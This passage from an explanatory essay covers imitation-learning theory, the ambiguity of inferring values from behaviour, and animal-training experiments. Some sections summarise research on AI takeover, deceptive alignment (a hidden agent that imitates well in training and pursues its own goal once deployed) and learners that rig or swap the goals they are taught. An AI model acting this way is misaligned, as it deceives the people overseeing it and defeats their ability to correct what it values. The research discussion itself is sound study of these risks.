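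The proof uses the fraction of journeys that contain a mistake. The driver who always takes the first turning wrongly has an error rate of 1% per step but 100% per journey, so a few journeys are enough to expose the fault. The learner and the teacher act identically until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same on the learner's journeys as on the teacher's. The older argument averaged the errors over the steps and then multiplied by $T$ twice to allow for the worst case.

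The result holds only if the learner uses much the same rule at every step, as drivers and language models do. If it has to learn a separate rule for each step, the length of a policy's description grows with $T$, the dependence on $T^2$ returns, and DAgger can do better. Foster, Block and Misra prove that when the steps share a rule and each carries a reward, no method can in general beat their bound by more than a constant factor, even if it can question the teacher. Their example uses only two situations, two actions and two candidate policies. For teachers who vary their actions at random, the general guarantee is weaker, and halving the shortfall can take four times as many demonstrations.

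The assumption most likely to fail is that the teacher's policy is among the candidates. In the video-game trials where DAgger clearly beat plain cloning, the learners were simple linear formulas applied to features of the screen, so they could hardly reproduce everything their teachers did. Foster and colleagues say their theory may not account for such cases.

### Steering wheels and other continuous controls

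Counting the journeys on which the learner and the parent never disagree works for choices such as "brake" or "drive on", or for the next word in a sentence. It doesn't work for steering, because the learner's angle will differ from the parent's by at least a fraction of a degree at almost every step. Steering requires measuring how large the differences become.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner's errors can grow exponentially. If every step enlarges an error by 10%, one millimetre becomes about 14 metres after 100 steps and 190 kilometres after 200. This can happen even in systems that look easy to control. In their main theorem, the system is *stable*, meaning that the effect of any push dies away exponentially fast, both when the teacher is in control and when nobody is. The teacher's policy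 is also smooth, meaning that similar situations get similar actions, and it involves no randomness. Yet for some such systems, every smooth, non-random policy a learner could produce does exponentially worse in use than on the teacher's demonstrations.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own teacher. Each teacher's corrections steady that teacher's system but would make the other swerve more and more. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe, because both systems settle down by themselves, but it would imitate both teachers poorly. Any smooth policy that imitates well on the demonstrations makes at least one of the systems unstable, and the learner's corrections then enlarge its errors.

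This result covers every method that works only from the recorded demonstrations, so changing the training procedure doesn't help. But Simchowitz and colleagues found that policies with abrupt changes, or with randomness that depends on the situation, can avoid the problem in their example. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also solve it. If the system is unstable when left alone, though, like a broom balanced on a hand, there are cases in which no method of any kind can avoid exponential growth in error when learning from the teacher's ordinary demonstrations.

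Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed two remedies that robot engineers already used. One is *action chunking*, in which the learner chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before looking again. This can help in a stable system because errors there fade by themselves, while a learner that reacts at every step can keep adding to them. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with long enough chunks, the learner's error when it performs the task is at most a constant multiple of its error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. Fairly short chunks are enough, but the learner must carry them out in full. Predicting several actions and then looking again after the first doesn't give the same protection.

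An unstable system needs the other remedy, because it can't be controlled safely without continual observation. While the teacher acts, a machine adds small random disturbances to the teacher's actions, but the record keeps the action the teacher intended in each situation. The teacher therefore has to show how to correct small errors, as a careful driver would if someone kept nudging the steering wheel. Some demonstrations must be left undisturbed, because the disturbances shift the whole path and the learner would otherwise never see the exact one it should follow. Zhang and colleagues prove that this method removes the exponential growth in error if the teacher can recover from small disturbances and both the teacher's policy and the system are smooth. Unlike DAgger, it needs only one round of demonstrations.

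### When the teacher sees more than the learner

All these results assume that the learner sees whatever the teacher uses to decide. Suppose instead that the parent brakes when the brake lights ahead come on, but the learner trains on footage that doesn't show those lights. The lights are on half the time, and braking is right exactly when they are on, so the parent is always right. The learner sees a parent who brakes half the time for no apparent reason. If it copies that habit, it will be right half the time, and so will any other policy that doesn't depend on the lights. More footage doesn't help. DAgger doesn't help either, because the parent's new answers would depend on the same lights the learner can't see.

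Junzhe Zhang, Daniel Kumor and Elias Bareinboim worked out when imitation is still possible, in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2020). Their method starts from a diagram with an arrow from each fact to the facts it affects. The action and the outcome may be connected in ways other than the action's own effect, as when brake lights both influence the parent's foot and signal a danger of collision. The learner needs a set of visible facts that accounts for all these other connections and includes no effects of the action. With such a set, the learner can match the teacher's results by taking each action as often as the teacher does when those facts are the same.

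For example, suppose the brake lights matter for safety only because the car ahead then slows down, and the learner can see it slowing. The learner can then do as well as the parent without seeing the lights. A hidden fact, such as a mood that makes the parent choose the left-hand lane, is also harmless if it is connected with the outcome only through the parent's action. If no suitable set exists, imitation fails in at least one possible world that fits the diagram. It may still be possible in the actual world, and the 2020 paper shows how to establish this, in some cases, from the numbers in the demonstrations.

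### Watching without seeing the actions

In learning from observation alone, the record leaves out the demonstrator's actions. If two cars differ only in which pedal is the brake, footage of the road looks the same from both. A learner that has only watched such footage cannot tell which pedal is the brake, and any fixed choice is wrong in one of the cars. The real-teacher version therefore fails for a learner that can only watch and has no other knowledge of cars.

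A learner that can also try the pedals will soon find out what they do, and can then look for actions that lead to the same situations as the teacher's. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Wen Sun and colleagues, 2019) proves that such a learner can come close to the teacher's performance in a practical number of trials if the policies it considers are suitable. It still can't learn actions that leave no trace in the footage, such as a glance in the mirror, but this doesn't matter if only the car's movement counts.

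A learner driver who knows what the pedals do can use that knowledge on every journey, but a record of a parent's actions on one route may not help on another. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) compares an imitator with a planner, which explores, learns how the world responds to its actions, and then plans. Both get the same number of episodes, spread over many tasks in the same world, and the planner also has a way of scoring success at each task. The planner's performance guarantee doesn't depend on the number of tasks. For any imitator, however, there are cases in which the average shortfall grows in proportion to the number of tasks until it reaches the maximum, because each demonstration shows the right actions for only one task.

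Planning has the advantage under the theorem only when there are a great many tasks. For tasks of 10 steps with 100 situations, 4 actions and an acceptable shortfall of 0.1, the threshold is about 40 million tasks, ignoring constant factors. The theorem also assumes a worst case for the imitator, and real journeys have much more in common with one another than the tasks in that case.

### Doing the task without copying the teacher

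A learner can sometimes do a task as well as its teacher even though it can't copy the teacher. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, using an extreme case with infinitely many questions where every answer is correct. A learner can therefore answer perfectly without seeing any demonstrations. But the teacher may still prefer "yes" on some questions and "no" on others with no pattern, and the learner can't work out from any number of demonstrations which answer the teacher prefers on questions it hasn't seen. So the claim that a learner can acquire any behaviour from demonstrations may be true if "behaviour" means doing the task, but false if it means reproducing the teacher's exact habits.

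The logarithmic loss rewards a learner for matching the teacher's habits. Suppose the learner is considering two theories about some questions, one in which only the answer 0 is correct and another in which both 0 and 1 are. If the teacher always answers 0, the learner can reproduce the recorded answers perfectly under either theory, so it can't use the loss on the record to choose between them. If it adopts the second theory and the first is true, it may answer 1 to new questions and get them all wrong, even though 0 is correct under both theories.

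Joshi and colleagues give a method that takes advantage of this. The learner gives each theory of correctness a weight, starting at 1, and chooses the answer for which the theories that accept it have the most total weight. It then sees a correct answer from the teacher but isn't told whether its own was also correct. It sets to zero the weight of every theory that rules out the teacher's answer, and doubles the weight of every theory that accepts the teacher's answer but rules out the learner's. The total weight never rises, and each mistake doubles the weight of the true theory. With $H$ theories the total starts at $H$, so the learner can make at most $\log_2 H$ mistakes.

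If each theory can be described in 1,000 bits, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however many correct answers each question has. This version of the method isn't practical, because it requires storing $2^{1000}$ weights, but it does prove that the demonstrations contain enough information to do the task well.

### Would a good imitator of humans be safe?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue that an advanced imitation learner probably wouldn't take control and let humanity die out. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A machine that did both would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and they expect that an advanced imitation learner "will likely imitate humans well". The argument requires the machine to behave like a person,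 not just do a job as well as one. Cohen and Hutter don't extend their conclusion to systems that plan over long periods or learn by reinforcement. It therefore doesn't cover current language models as a whole, because developers usually follow the imitation stage with reinforcement learning.

In this argument, imitating humans "well" has to mean staying close to their behaviour throughout the learner's use, including in situations that the learner's own actions bring about. A low average error on recorded human behaviour isn't enough, because a learner with an error rate of 1% can ruin every journey. If the probability of every possible event is the same, to within some margin $d$, whether the learner or a human is acting, then the learner's chance of causing a catastrophe is at most $d$ higher than the human's.

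Foster, Block and Misra's theory can be used to estimate how much data would guarantee this. If a learner chooses among $H$ policies using $n$ demonstrations, then with confidence $1-\delta$, its chance of performing an act that the human demonstrators would never perform is at most $2\ln(H/\delta)/n$ in one new episode. For policies with 1,000-bit descriptions and 99% confidence, getting this chance below one in a million takes about 1.4 billion demonstrations. Large neural networks have billions of weights, so their descriptions are millions of times longer and the guarantee would need far more data than exists. Networks usually learn from far fewer examples than such formulas require, but this has been observed in their typical behaviour, and Cohen and Hutter need it to hold for very rare acts.

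The calculation also assumes that new episodes come from the same source as the demonstrations. An AI system running as a million copies, or holding powers that no person has held, would be in situations for which there is no human behaviour to copy. Cohen and Hutter would presumably answer that a good imitator would still act as a human would in that position, but the demonstrations alone can't guarantee that imitation carries over to new situations.

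Cohen and Hutter devote most of their paper to answering six arguments that imitators would be dangerous. Two of these arguments are that the learner might copy the wrong thing. The AI researcher David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" may be a simpler description of some human actions than "achieve it as a human would", and that the best possible way might include taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to explain all its data, which is full of obviously human limitations. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a language model that takes its own output for a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story. They reply that a human author can write that a character conquers the world but can't write a plan that would work, and that a good imitation of the author couldn't either.

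Others suggest that a part of the learner could pursue goals of its own. Yudkowsky proposed in two separate arguments that good prediction needs an internal process that decides what to think about, and that a system able to imitate human planning must itself be able to plan. Either process might find that control over humanity would serve its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that the first process has only affected a calculation inside a computer, so the simplest account of its effects is that they end when the calculation does. The second process could produce a plan, but that plan is only numbers in memory. An internal planner might work out which emails to send, but no one has shown that any part of the system would send them.

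Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the possibility that a predictor would give significant weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data and will insert a harmful "mistake" at a crucial moment. He considers this only possibly correct. Cohen and Hutter object that the same data has a simpler explanation without those beings. This reply, like the one about the internal process that directs attention, assumes that the learner prefers the simpler explanation and that Cohen and Hutter have correctly judged which one is simpler. Both are assumptions about inductive bias, and no theorem establishes them for large neural networks.

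The last argument adapts work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on *deceptive alignment*. An agent that forms inside the network might imitate humans perfectly during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursue its own goal once the system is in use. Accurate imitation in training would then be no evidence of accurate imitation later. Cohen and Hutter reply that such an agent would have no reason to believe in a world that continues after each training step. They add that its only use in training would be to approve the work of the part that imitates humans. A fixed "yes" would do that equally well, so training should gradually remove the agent.

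They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design, and designs that reuse the same weights for several purposes complicate it. Their point about the agent's beliefs is also weaker for language models than for other imitators, since their training text includes descriptions of how developers train and use language models.

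## Mathematical results on inferring values from behaviour

A learner that imitates its teacher perfectly may still have a different motive. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer what a teacher values from what the teacher does. Researchers represent values as a *reward function*, a numerical score for outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner is given a reward function and looks for a policy that scores well, whereas in the inverse problem it is given the teacher's policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A learner that found the right reward function could use it to decide what to do in situations the teacher never met.

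### Which rewards explain a policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave an exact test for whether a reward function explains a policy. Let $R$ list the reward for being in each situation. The teacher discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$, so if $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its size. The table $P_\pi$ gives the chance of moving from each situation to each other one when the teacher follows policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ gives the same chances when the teacher takes action $a$. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

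$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0.$$

The expression $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the total discounted reward the teacher can expect when starting from each situation and following $\pi$. The condition therefore compares following the policy with doing something else once and then returning to it. If no single departure raises the total from any situation, the policy is optimal.

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, because the left-hand side is then zero for every action. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate, since it makes every other policy optimal too. More observation can't rule it out, because someone who cares about nothing might behave in any way. Even if the learner excludes it, infinitely many other solutions usually remain, and some of them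 imply different next actions.

### Two motives for stopping at a red light

The two motives for stopping at red lights, care for pedestrians and fear of fines, can be written as reward functions:

| Outcome | Cares about pedestrians | Fears fines |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for green | −1 | −1 |
| Runs the light, camera present | −10 | −10 |
| Runs the light, no camera | −10 | 0 |

Nothing later in the journey depends on the choice, so Ng and Russell's condition reduces to comparing the scores in the table. At a junction with a camera, waiting scores $-1-(-10) = 9$ more than running the light under both reward functions. At a junction without one, waiting still scores 9 more for the parent who cares about pedestrians, but 1 less for the parent who fears fines. If every light in the record had a camera, the learner could not tell which parent it was watching, however many journeys it saw.

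Ng and Russell knew that many reward functions would fit, and suggested choosing the one under which the teacher's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes the standard version of this rule, which also subtracts a penalty for the total size of the rewards. Here the margins are equal, but the sizes add up to 21 in the first column and 11 in the second, so the rule selects the second, in which the parent fears fines.

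Other ambiguities remain even if the learner sees every junction. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each situation, with 0 for the end of the journey, and add

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from situation $s$ to situation $s'$. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this change, called *potential-based shaping*, leaves the best policy as it was. Say $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\Phi$ is 2 at the start, 5 on the motorway and 1 in the village. Going by motorway adds $0.9 \times 5 - 2 = 2.5$ on the first move and $-5$ on the second, which discounting reduces to $-4.5$. The total change is $-2$. Going through the village adds $-1.1$ and then $-0.9$, which is also $-2$. On any route, each number that $\Phi$ contributes on arrival cancels on departure, leaving only the one for the starting point. A parent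 who loves joining the motorway and hates leaving it can therefore drive exactly like one who only wants to arrive.

Shaping hides the motive but is harmless in practice, because the two parents would also drive alike on any other road network, as long as they discount the future at the same rate. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identified a more dangerous ambiguity that unlimited data cannot resolve either. Suppose a road leads to the beach or to a traffic jam with equal probability. A parent who scores the beach 10 and the jam 0 expects 5, and so does a parent who scores them the other way round. They behave identically until a new bypass raises the chance of reaching the beach to 90%, after which the first parent expects 9 and the second expects 1.

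A learner that only has to do the same task as the expert under the same conditions does not need to identify the expert's reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a method that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by that function, though it may never recover the function itself.

### Watching the teacher in several environments

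When conditions do change, it helps if the learner has watched the teacher in more than one environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out how much this helps when the teacher is *noisily rational*, meaning that better actions are more likely but every action has some chance. With 100 situations and 4 actions in each, there are 400 unknown rewards. The probabilities of the 4 actions must add up to 1, so the teacher's behaviour in one environment gives only 3 independent numbers per situation, or 300 in total. That leaves 100 unknowns, one for each situation, because the learner can't separate the reward for an action from the value of the situation it leads to.

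Watching a teacher with the same values in a second environment, where actions have different consequences, gives another 300 numbers. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, this determines the rewards except for a constant added to all of them, which never affects a choice. A second teacher with the same values but a different discount rate can serve the same purpose. But if the two environments or discount rates are too similar, small errors in estimating the teachers' habits become large errors in the rewards.

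Amin and Singh considered an experimenter who can design environments in which any action has any consequences. The experimenter first finds the teacher's best and worst situations by offering choices between pairs. For each remaining situation, the experimenter offers a choice between staying in it and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the teacher switches. With 100 situations, about 21 of these environments are enough to estimate every reward to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulated mazes where the experimenter could only move walls and rewards went up to 10, even the best estimates from a single maze were wrong by more than 5 on some square.

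Some values never show up in behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that rewards can remain ambiguous when the teacher cannot control some facts about the world. For example, a parent who loves sunshine drives the same way as one who hates it if neither can change the weather.

### Teachers who may be irrational

These results all assume that the learner knows how the teacher turns values into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the policy, $p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function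 into that policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

The most troubling case is a reversal of every sign. A parent who scores waiting −1 and running a red light −10, and picks the higher score, will wait, and so will a parent who scores them 1 and 10 and picks the lower. Maximising $R$ and minimising $-R$ give the same action in every possible environment, so watching the parent in more environments doesn't help the learner tell them apart. But a learner that adopted the second parent's scores, and was competent at maximising them, would run every red light.

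Armstrong and Mindermann also give a less perverse example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and Alice is acting sensibly in both cases, given her estimate of who will win.

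### Why simplicity doesn't help

Preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists do, does not rule out empty explanations of a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. Suppose the shortest description of everything a person would do takes a million bits. Any planner and reward function that together produce this behaviour must take at least about a million bits too, because running the planner on the reward function gives the behaviour. Attaching the million bits to "this person wants nothing and simply acts as follows" or "this person wants to do exactly the following" gives an explanation barely longer than that minimum.

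A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's values would need a figure for each such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the empty ones.

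The problem with reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length of a program, since "pick the lowest score" is as short as "pick the highest". A strict preference for simplicity would still count a difference of a few bits, but any such difference depends on the programming language.

### Adding assumptions about the teacher

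The learner can rule out the reversed explanation by assuming that people are more likely to do what serves their values. The usual form of this assumption, noisy rationality, also lets the learner measure how strongly the teacher prefers something. In a common version, the odds of choosing one action over another are $e^{\beta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their value and $\beta$ measures how consistent the teacher is. If $\beta$ is 1 and a parent chooses one of two routes nine times in ten, the difference is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If $\beta$ is actually 0.5, the difference is twice as large.

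Mistakes that people make repeatedly cause more trouble than random ones, because the learner takes them for preferences. An impatient parent accepts a parking space worth 5 now instead of driving two steps further to one worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.7, the parent values the further space at only $10 \times 0.7^2 = 4.9$. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.9 will conclude that the further space is worth at most $5/0.81$, or about 6.2, which rules out the true value of 10. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) finds that this can happen even with several teachers whose behaviour would otherwise be enough to identify the rewards.

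Better models of people reduce such errors. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) review attempts to include human impatience and attitudes to risk. They also derive exact conditions for how far a teacher can depart from several standard models before the learner draws false conclusions. They don't expect any model to be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

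People do infer one another's values, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Such assumptions are called an inductive bias, and a machine would need a similar one.

### Choosing examples and explaining them

A teacher who knows what the learner might get wrong can choose an example that rules out the mistake. If the parent waits at one red light without a camera, the learner can reject the table's explanation that the parent only fears fines, because such a parent loses 1 by waiting there and gains nothing. But the learner also has to know what the parent believes. If the parent suspects a 20% chance of a hidden camera, running the light brings an average loss of 2, so a parent who only fears fines will also wait.

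A well-chosen example can also fail because the learner doesn't notice what matters to the teacher. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) studies this problem. Suppose one route scores 10 for speed and 0 for scenery, another scores 7 for both, and a third scores 0 for speed and 10 for scenery. A teacher who values both equally takes the middle route. A learner that sees only speed can explain choosing the first route by a love of speed and the third by a dislike of it, but it can explain the middle route only as indifference to speed or a mistake.

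An explanation can cover situations that no one has time to demonstrate. "I stop because someone might be crossing" applies to every junction, with or without a camera. But speaking is also behaviour, and a planner with reversed signs can account for it just as it accounts for driving. The learner therefore has to assume that people usually mean what they say about their values. Even then, the explanation may be unreliable, since people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Researchers have tested how much reasons add to examples when teaching language models.

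### Learners with a reason to steer the lesson

A learner that acts while it is still finding out what to value can influence what it is taught. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who wants the highest score from whatever values it ends up with will ask the mother, even if asking her lowers its score by 1 under either career, because it would still get 9, compared with 1 from asking the father.

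Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the learner's actions can change the reward function it should expect to end up with. They tested a simple example on a small grid, where one square held money, the reward for a banker, and another held a stethoscope, the reward for a doctor. The learner could ask either parent which career was right, and the mother's answer counted as correct. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the learner avoided asking. Until it asked, its rules treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it valued the money at 5, half of the 10 it would be worth to a banker. It took the money, for a reward of 4.9 under those rules. Judged by the mother's answer, it earned −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

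A learner can still manipulate the goal it learns even if its actions can't change the expected result of learning. For example, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is supposed to be for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals assigned to the two sides. It still has an even chance of getting the goal of a white win, so the process is not riggable in the formal sense. But after a swap, its goal is always for its own side to lose, which is much easier to achieve.

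Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the right values as those the teacher would have given if the learner had not interfered. For example, the machine could be told to pursue the goal that someone *would have* written in an envelope if nobody had switched the machine on. The machine could still write its own message, but would gain nothing by it. However, the designers must settle in advance what counts as asking, as a parent and as interference. Armstrong and colleagues also expect that almost any process that people can modify while the machine is running will be riggable, which is a problem for teachers who want to correct their lessons as they go.

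The motive arises in agents that plan ahead to score well by their eventual values. A learner trained purely by behaviour cloning only predicts the teacher's next action, so it has no such motive. An agent with the motive is steering towards values it doesn't yet have, which also makes the problem different from the resistance to change that Bostrom described.

### Consequences for the carry-over version

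The carry-over version's claim about values is false if it means that demonstrations alone are enough. A learner that makes no assumptions about how people's actions relate to what they want cannot learn values from any amount of behaviour. With suitable assumptions, a few examples may be enough. The claim about behaviour in new situations is easier to satisfy, because a learner with the wrong reward function can still act correctly wherever the wrong and right functions lead to the same action.

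A teacher who wants to check what the learner has come to value must in turn infer a reward function from the learner's behaviour, and assumptions that work for people may not suit a machine. Tests in which rival values lead to different actions can rule out some of those values, and researchers use such tests to find out whether language models have picked up deep values or surface preferences. Looking inside the learner may also help. If Alice were a program, her code would show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, as long as the names in the code were accurate.

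## Experiments on animals and children

Psychologists have had to find out by experiment which lessons a pig or a child learns easily, because no one can work this out from mathematics alone. In some of the most informative experiments, the attempt to teach failed.

### Pigs and raccoons that wouldn't bank their coins

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, ran a company that used food rewards to train animals for zoos, shop displays and television commercials. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), they reported training over 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, cockatoos and whales, but most of the paper is about their failures.

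In one act, a pig had to pick up large wooden coins and carry them several feet to a piggy bank, usually earning food after every four or five coins. One pig after another learned this quickly and did it eagerly at first, but slowed down over the following weeks. A pig would drop its coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and didn't earn enough food in a day. Making the pig hungrier made the problem worse.

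A raccoon learned to pick up a coin and, with some difficulty, to let go of it in a metal box. When its trainers, the Brelands, required two coins, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing earned no food, yet it got worse with time. At least a fifth of the chickens trained to peck plastic capsules off a slide began dragging the capsules into the cage and hammering them on the floor. Other chickens only had to stand on a platform for about 15 seconds. Over half of them scratched at it so vigorously that the Brelands changed their plans and exhibited a dancing chicken.

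In each case, the unwanted behaviour was part of how the species gets its food. Pigs root in the ground, raccoons rub and wash their prey, and chickens scratch the soil and break open seed pods. The Brelands called this pattern *instinctive drift*. When an animal has strong instincts close to the trained action, its behaviour gradually moves towards the instinctive behaviour, even if this delays or prevents the reward.

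Keller and Marian Breland concluded in "The Misbehavior of Organisms" (1961) that behaviourists had relied on three unstated and false assumptions: that an animal comes to the laboratory as a virtual blank slate, that differences between species are insignificant, and that all responses can be linked about equally easily to all stimuli. John Watson's promise that he could train any one of a dozen healthy infants for any occupation depends on much the same view of the learner.

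The Brelands' paper recounts their experience as animal trainers and has no comparison groups. It gives rough percentages for the chickens but none for the pigs. The Brelands also chose not to discuss how trainers might overcome the problems, so the paper doesn't rule out that some other training could have kept the pigs at work. The pigs learned to bank coins and did it well for weeks, but they didn't keep it up, even though the reward never changed.

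### Whether the coins had become food

The Brelands called these cases "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory". The usual view at the time was that actions that bring a reward quickly should replace actions that delay it. Rooting delayed the pig's food, so on this view the pig should have stopped rooting.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, argued that conditioning could explain much of the drift. A dog will salivate at a signal that regularly comes before food, and a pig may similarly start to treat a coin as food if food regularly follows it. This would also explain why the drift took weeks to appear, since food didn't regularly follow the coin until the pig had learned to bank it reliably.

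Experiments on pigeons support this explanation. If a light comes on shortly before each delivery of food, pigeons start to peck the light, although they don't need to peck it to get the food. In an experiment by Williams and Williams, a peck turned the light off and cancelled the food. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that most of the birds pecked less than usual but didn't stop, and lost a significant amount of food. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* describes pigeons in a long box with the light at one end and the food at the other. They kept going to peck the light even when this made them too late to eat.

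Staddon and Simmelhag suggested how such a habit could last even though it loses the bird food. Pecking cancels the food, so the bird gets less of it and its tendency to peck weakens. As the bird pecks less, food follows the light more often, which revives the pecking. The bird settles into pecking some of the time.

A later experiment by Sanabria and colleagues found much less of this self-defeating pecking. Lesaint and colleagues reproduced both results with a model in which two learning systems share control of the bird. One system plans ahead using what the bird has learned about consequences, and the other attaches value to objects that come before food and draws the bird towards them. In the model, birds that rely more on the second system peck more persistently, so the results may differ because the birds in the two experiments relied on it to different degrees. This is only a possible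 explanation, because Lesaint and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match the results.

The idea that the coin stands for food also leaves some behaviour unexplained. A chicken eats by pecking, so if it treated the platform as food, it should peck it, not scratch it. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that predictable food puts an animal into a state in which many of its species' food-getting habits become more likely. Conditioning can explain why the coin matters to a pig or a raccoon, but not why the pig roots it and the raccoon rubs it, which only the animal's nature explains.

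*The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) presents a model of animal learning in which both food signals and a species' predispositions can influence behaviour. An animal learns a value $v_B$ for each action $B$, which can include the learned value of a signal that food is coming. It then chooses like a noisily rational teacher, with the probability of each action proportional to $e^{\beta_B v_B}$, except that $\beta_B$ can be larger for actions to which the species is predisposed. Suppose a pig has learned a value of 5 for banking a coin and 4 for rooting it, because rooting postpones the food. If $\beta$ is 1 for both actions, the pig roots $e^4/(e^4+e^5)$ of the time, or 27%. If $\beta$ is 1.5 for rooting, this rises to 73%, even though the pig has correctly learned that banking has the higher value.

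Instinctive drift therefore shows that reward alone doesn't decide what a trained animal does, but it is compatible with most of conditioning theory. In a 2001 interview published by CattleDog Publishing, Marian Breland explained that "The Misbehavior of Organisms" was not a rejection of Skinner's methods, although Skinner at first thought it was. Her company used those methods to train more than 15,000 animals over 47 years.

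### What rats blame for illness

The Brelands' third assumption, that any response goes with any stimulus, was tested more rigorously a few years later. The psychologist John Garcia was studying the effects of low doses of radiation when he noticed that irradiated rats drank less from the plastic bottles in the radiation chamber but drank normally from the glass bottles in their home cages. He suspected that the plastic gave the water a taste, and that the rats had linked this taste with feeling ill.

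In Garcia and Koelling's *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (1966), rats drank sweetened water from a spout, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. Radiation or a lithium injection then made some of the rats ill, while others got an electric shock to the feet. Later the researchers tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite.

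This reversal rules out some simple explanations. If the taste had just been easier to notice, both groups should have avoided it more. If illness had just been a worse punishment than shock, the ill rats should have avoided everything more.

But the experiment had no control groups, as Domjan (2015) explains in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. A shock might make a rat nervous of any light or noise for a while, and an illness might put it off any unfamiliar taste, without the rat learning what caused what. Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects occurred but faded within minutes or hours. They then gave every conditioned rat both a shock and an illness, on different days, with only one of them following the cue, which was either a taste or a light. After a single pairing, the rats almost completely avoided a taste that had preceded illness or a light that had preceded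 a shock. They showed no sign of having learned to associate a taste with a shock or a light with illness.

Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals had rejected the original paper. Garcia and colleagues repeated the experiment using the size and taste of food pellets as cues, and the rats again linked taste with illness and size with shock.

The bias can be an advantage. Food is a much more common cause of nausea than a flash of light is, so a rat that considers only tastes has fewer explanations to choose from and can learn to avoid a poison after one meal. But it will miss a real connection between a light and an illness. The bias is not absolute. Domjan notes that other researchers, under very different conditions, have taught rats to avoid a taste by pairing it with shock, so a lesson that fails in one form may still work in another.

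### Monkeys that learned to fear snakes but not flowers

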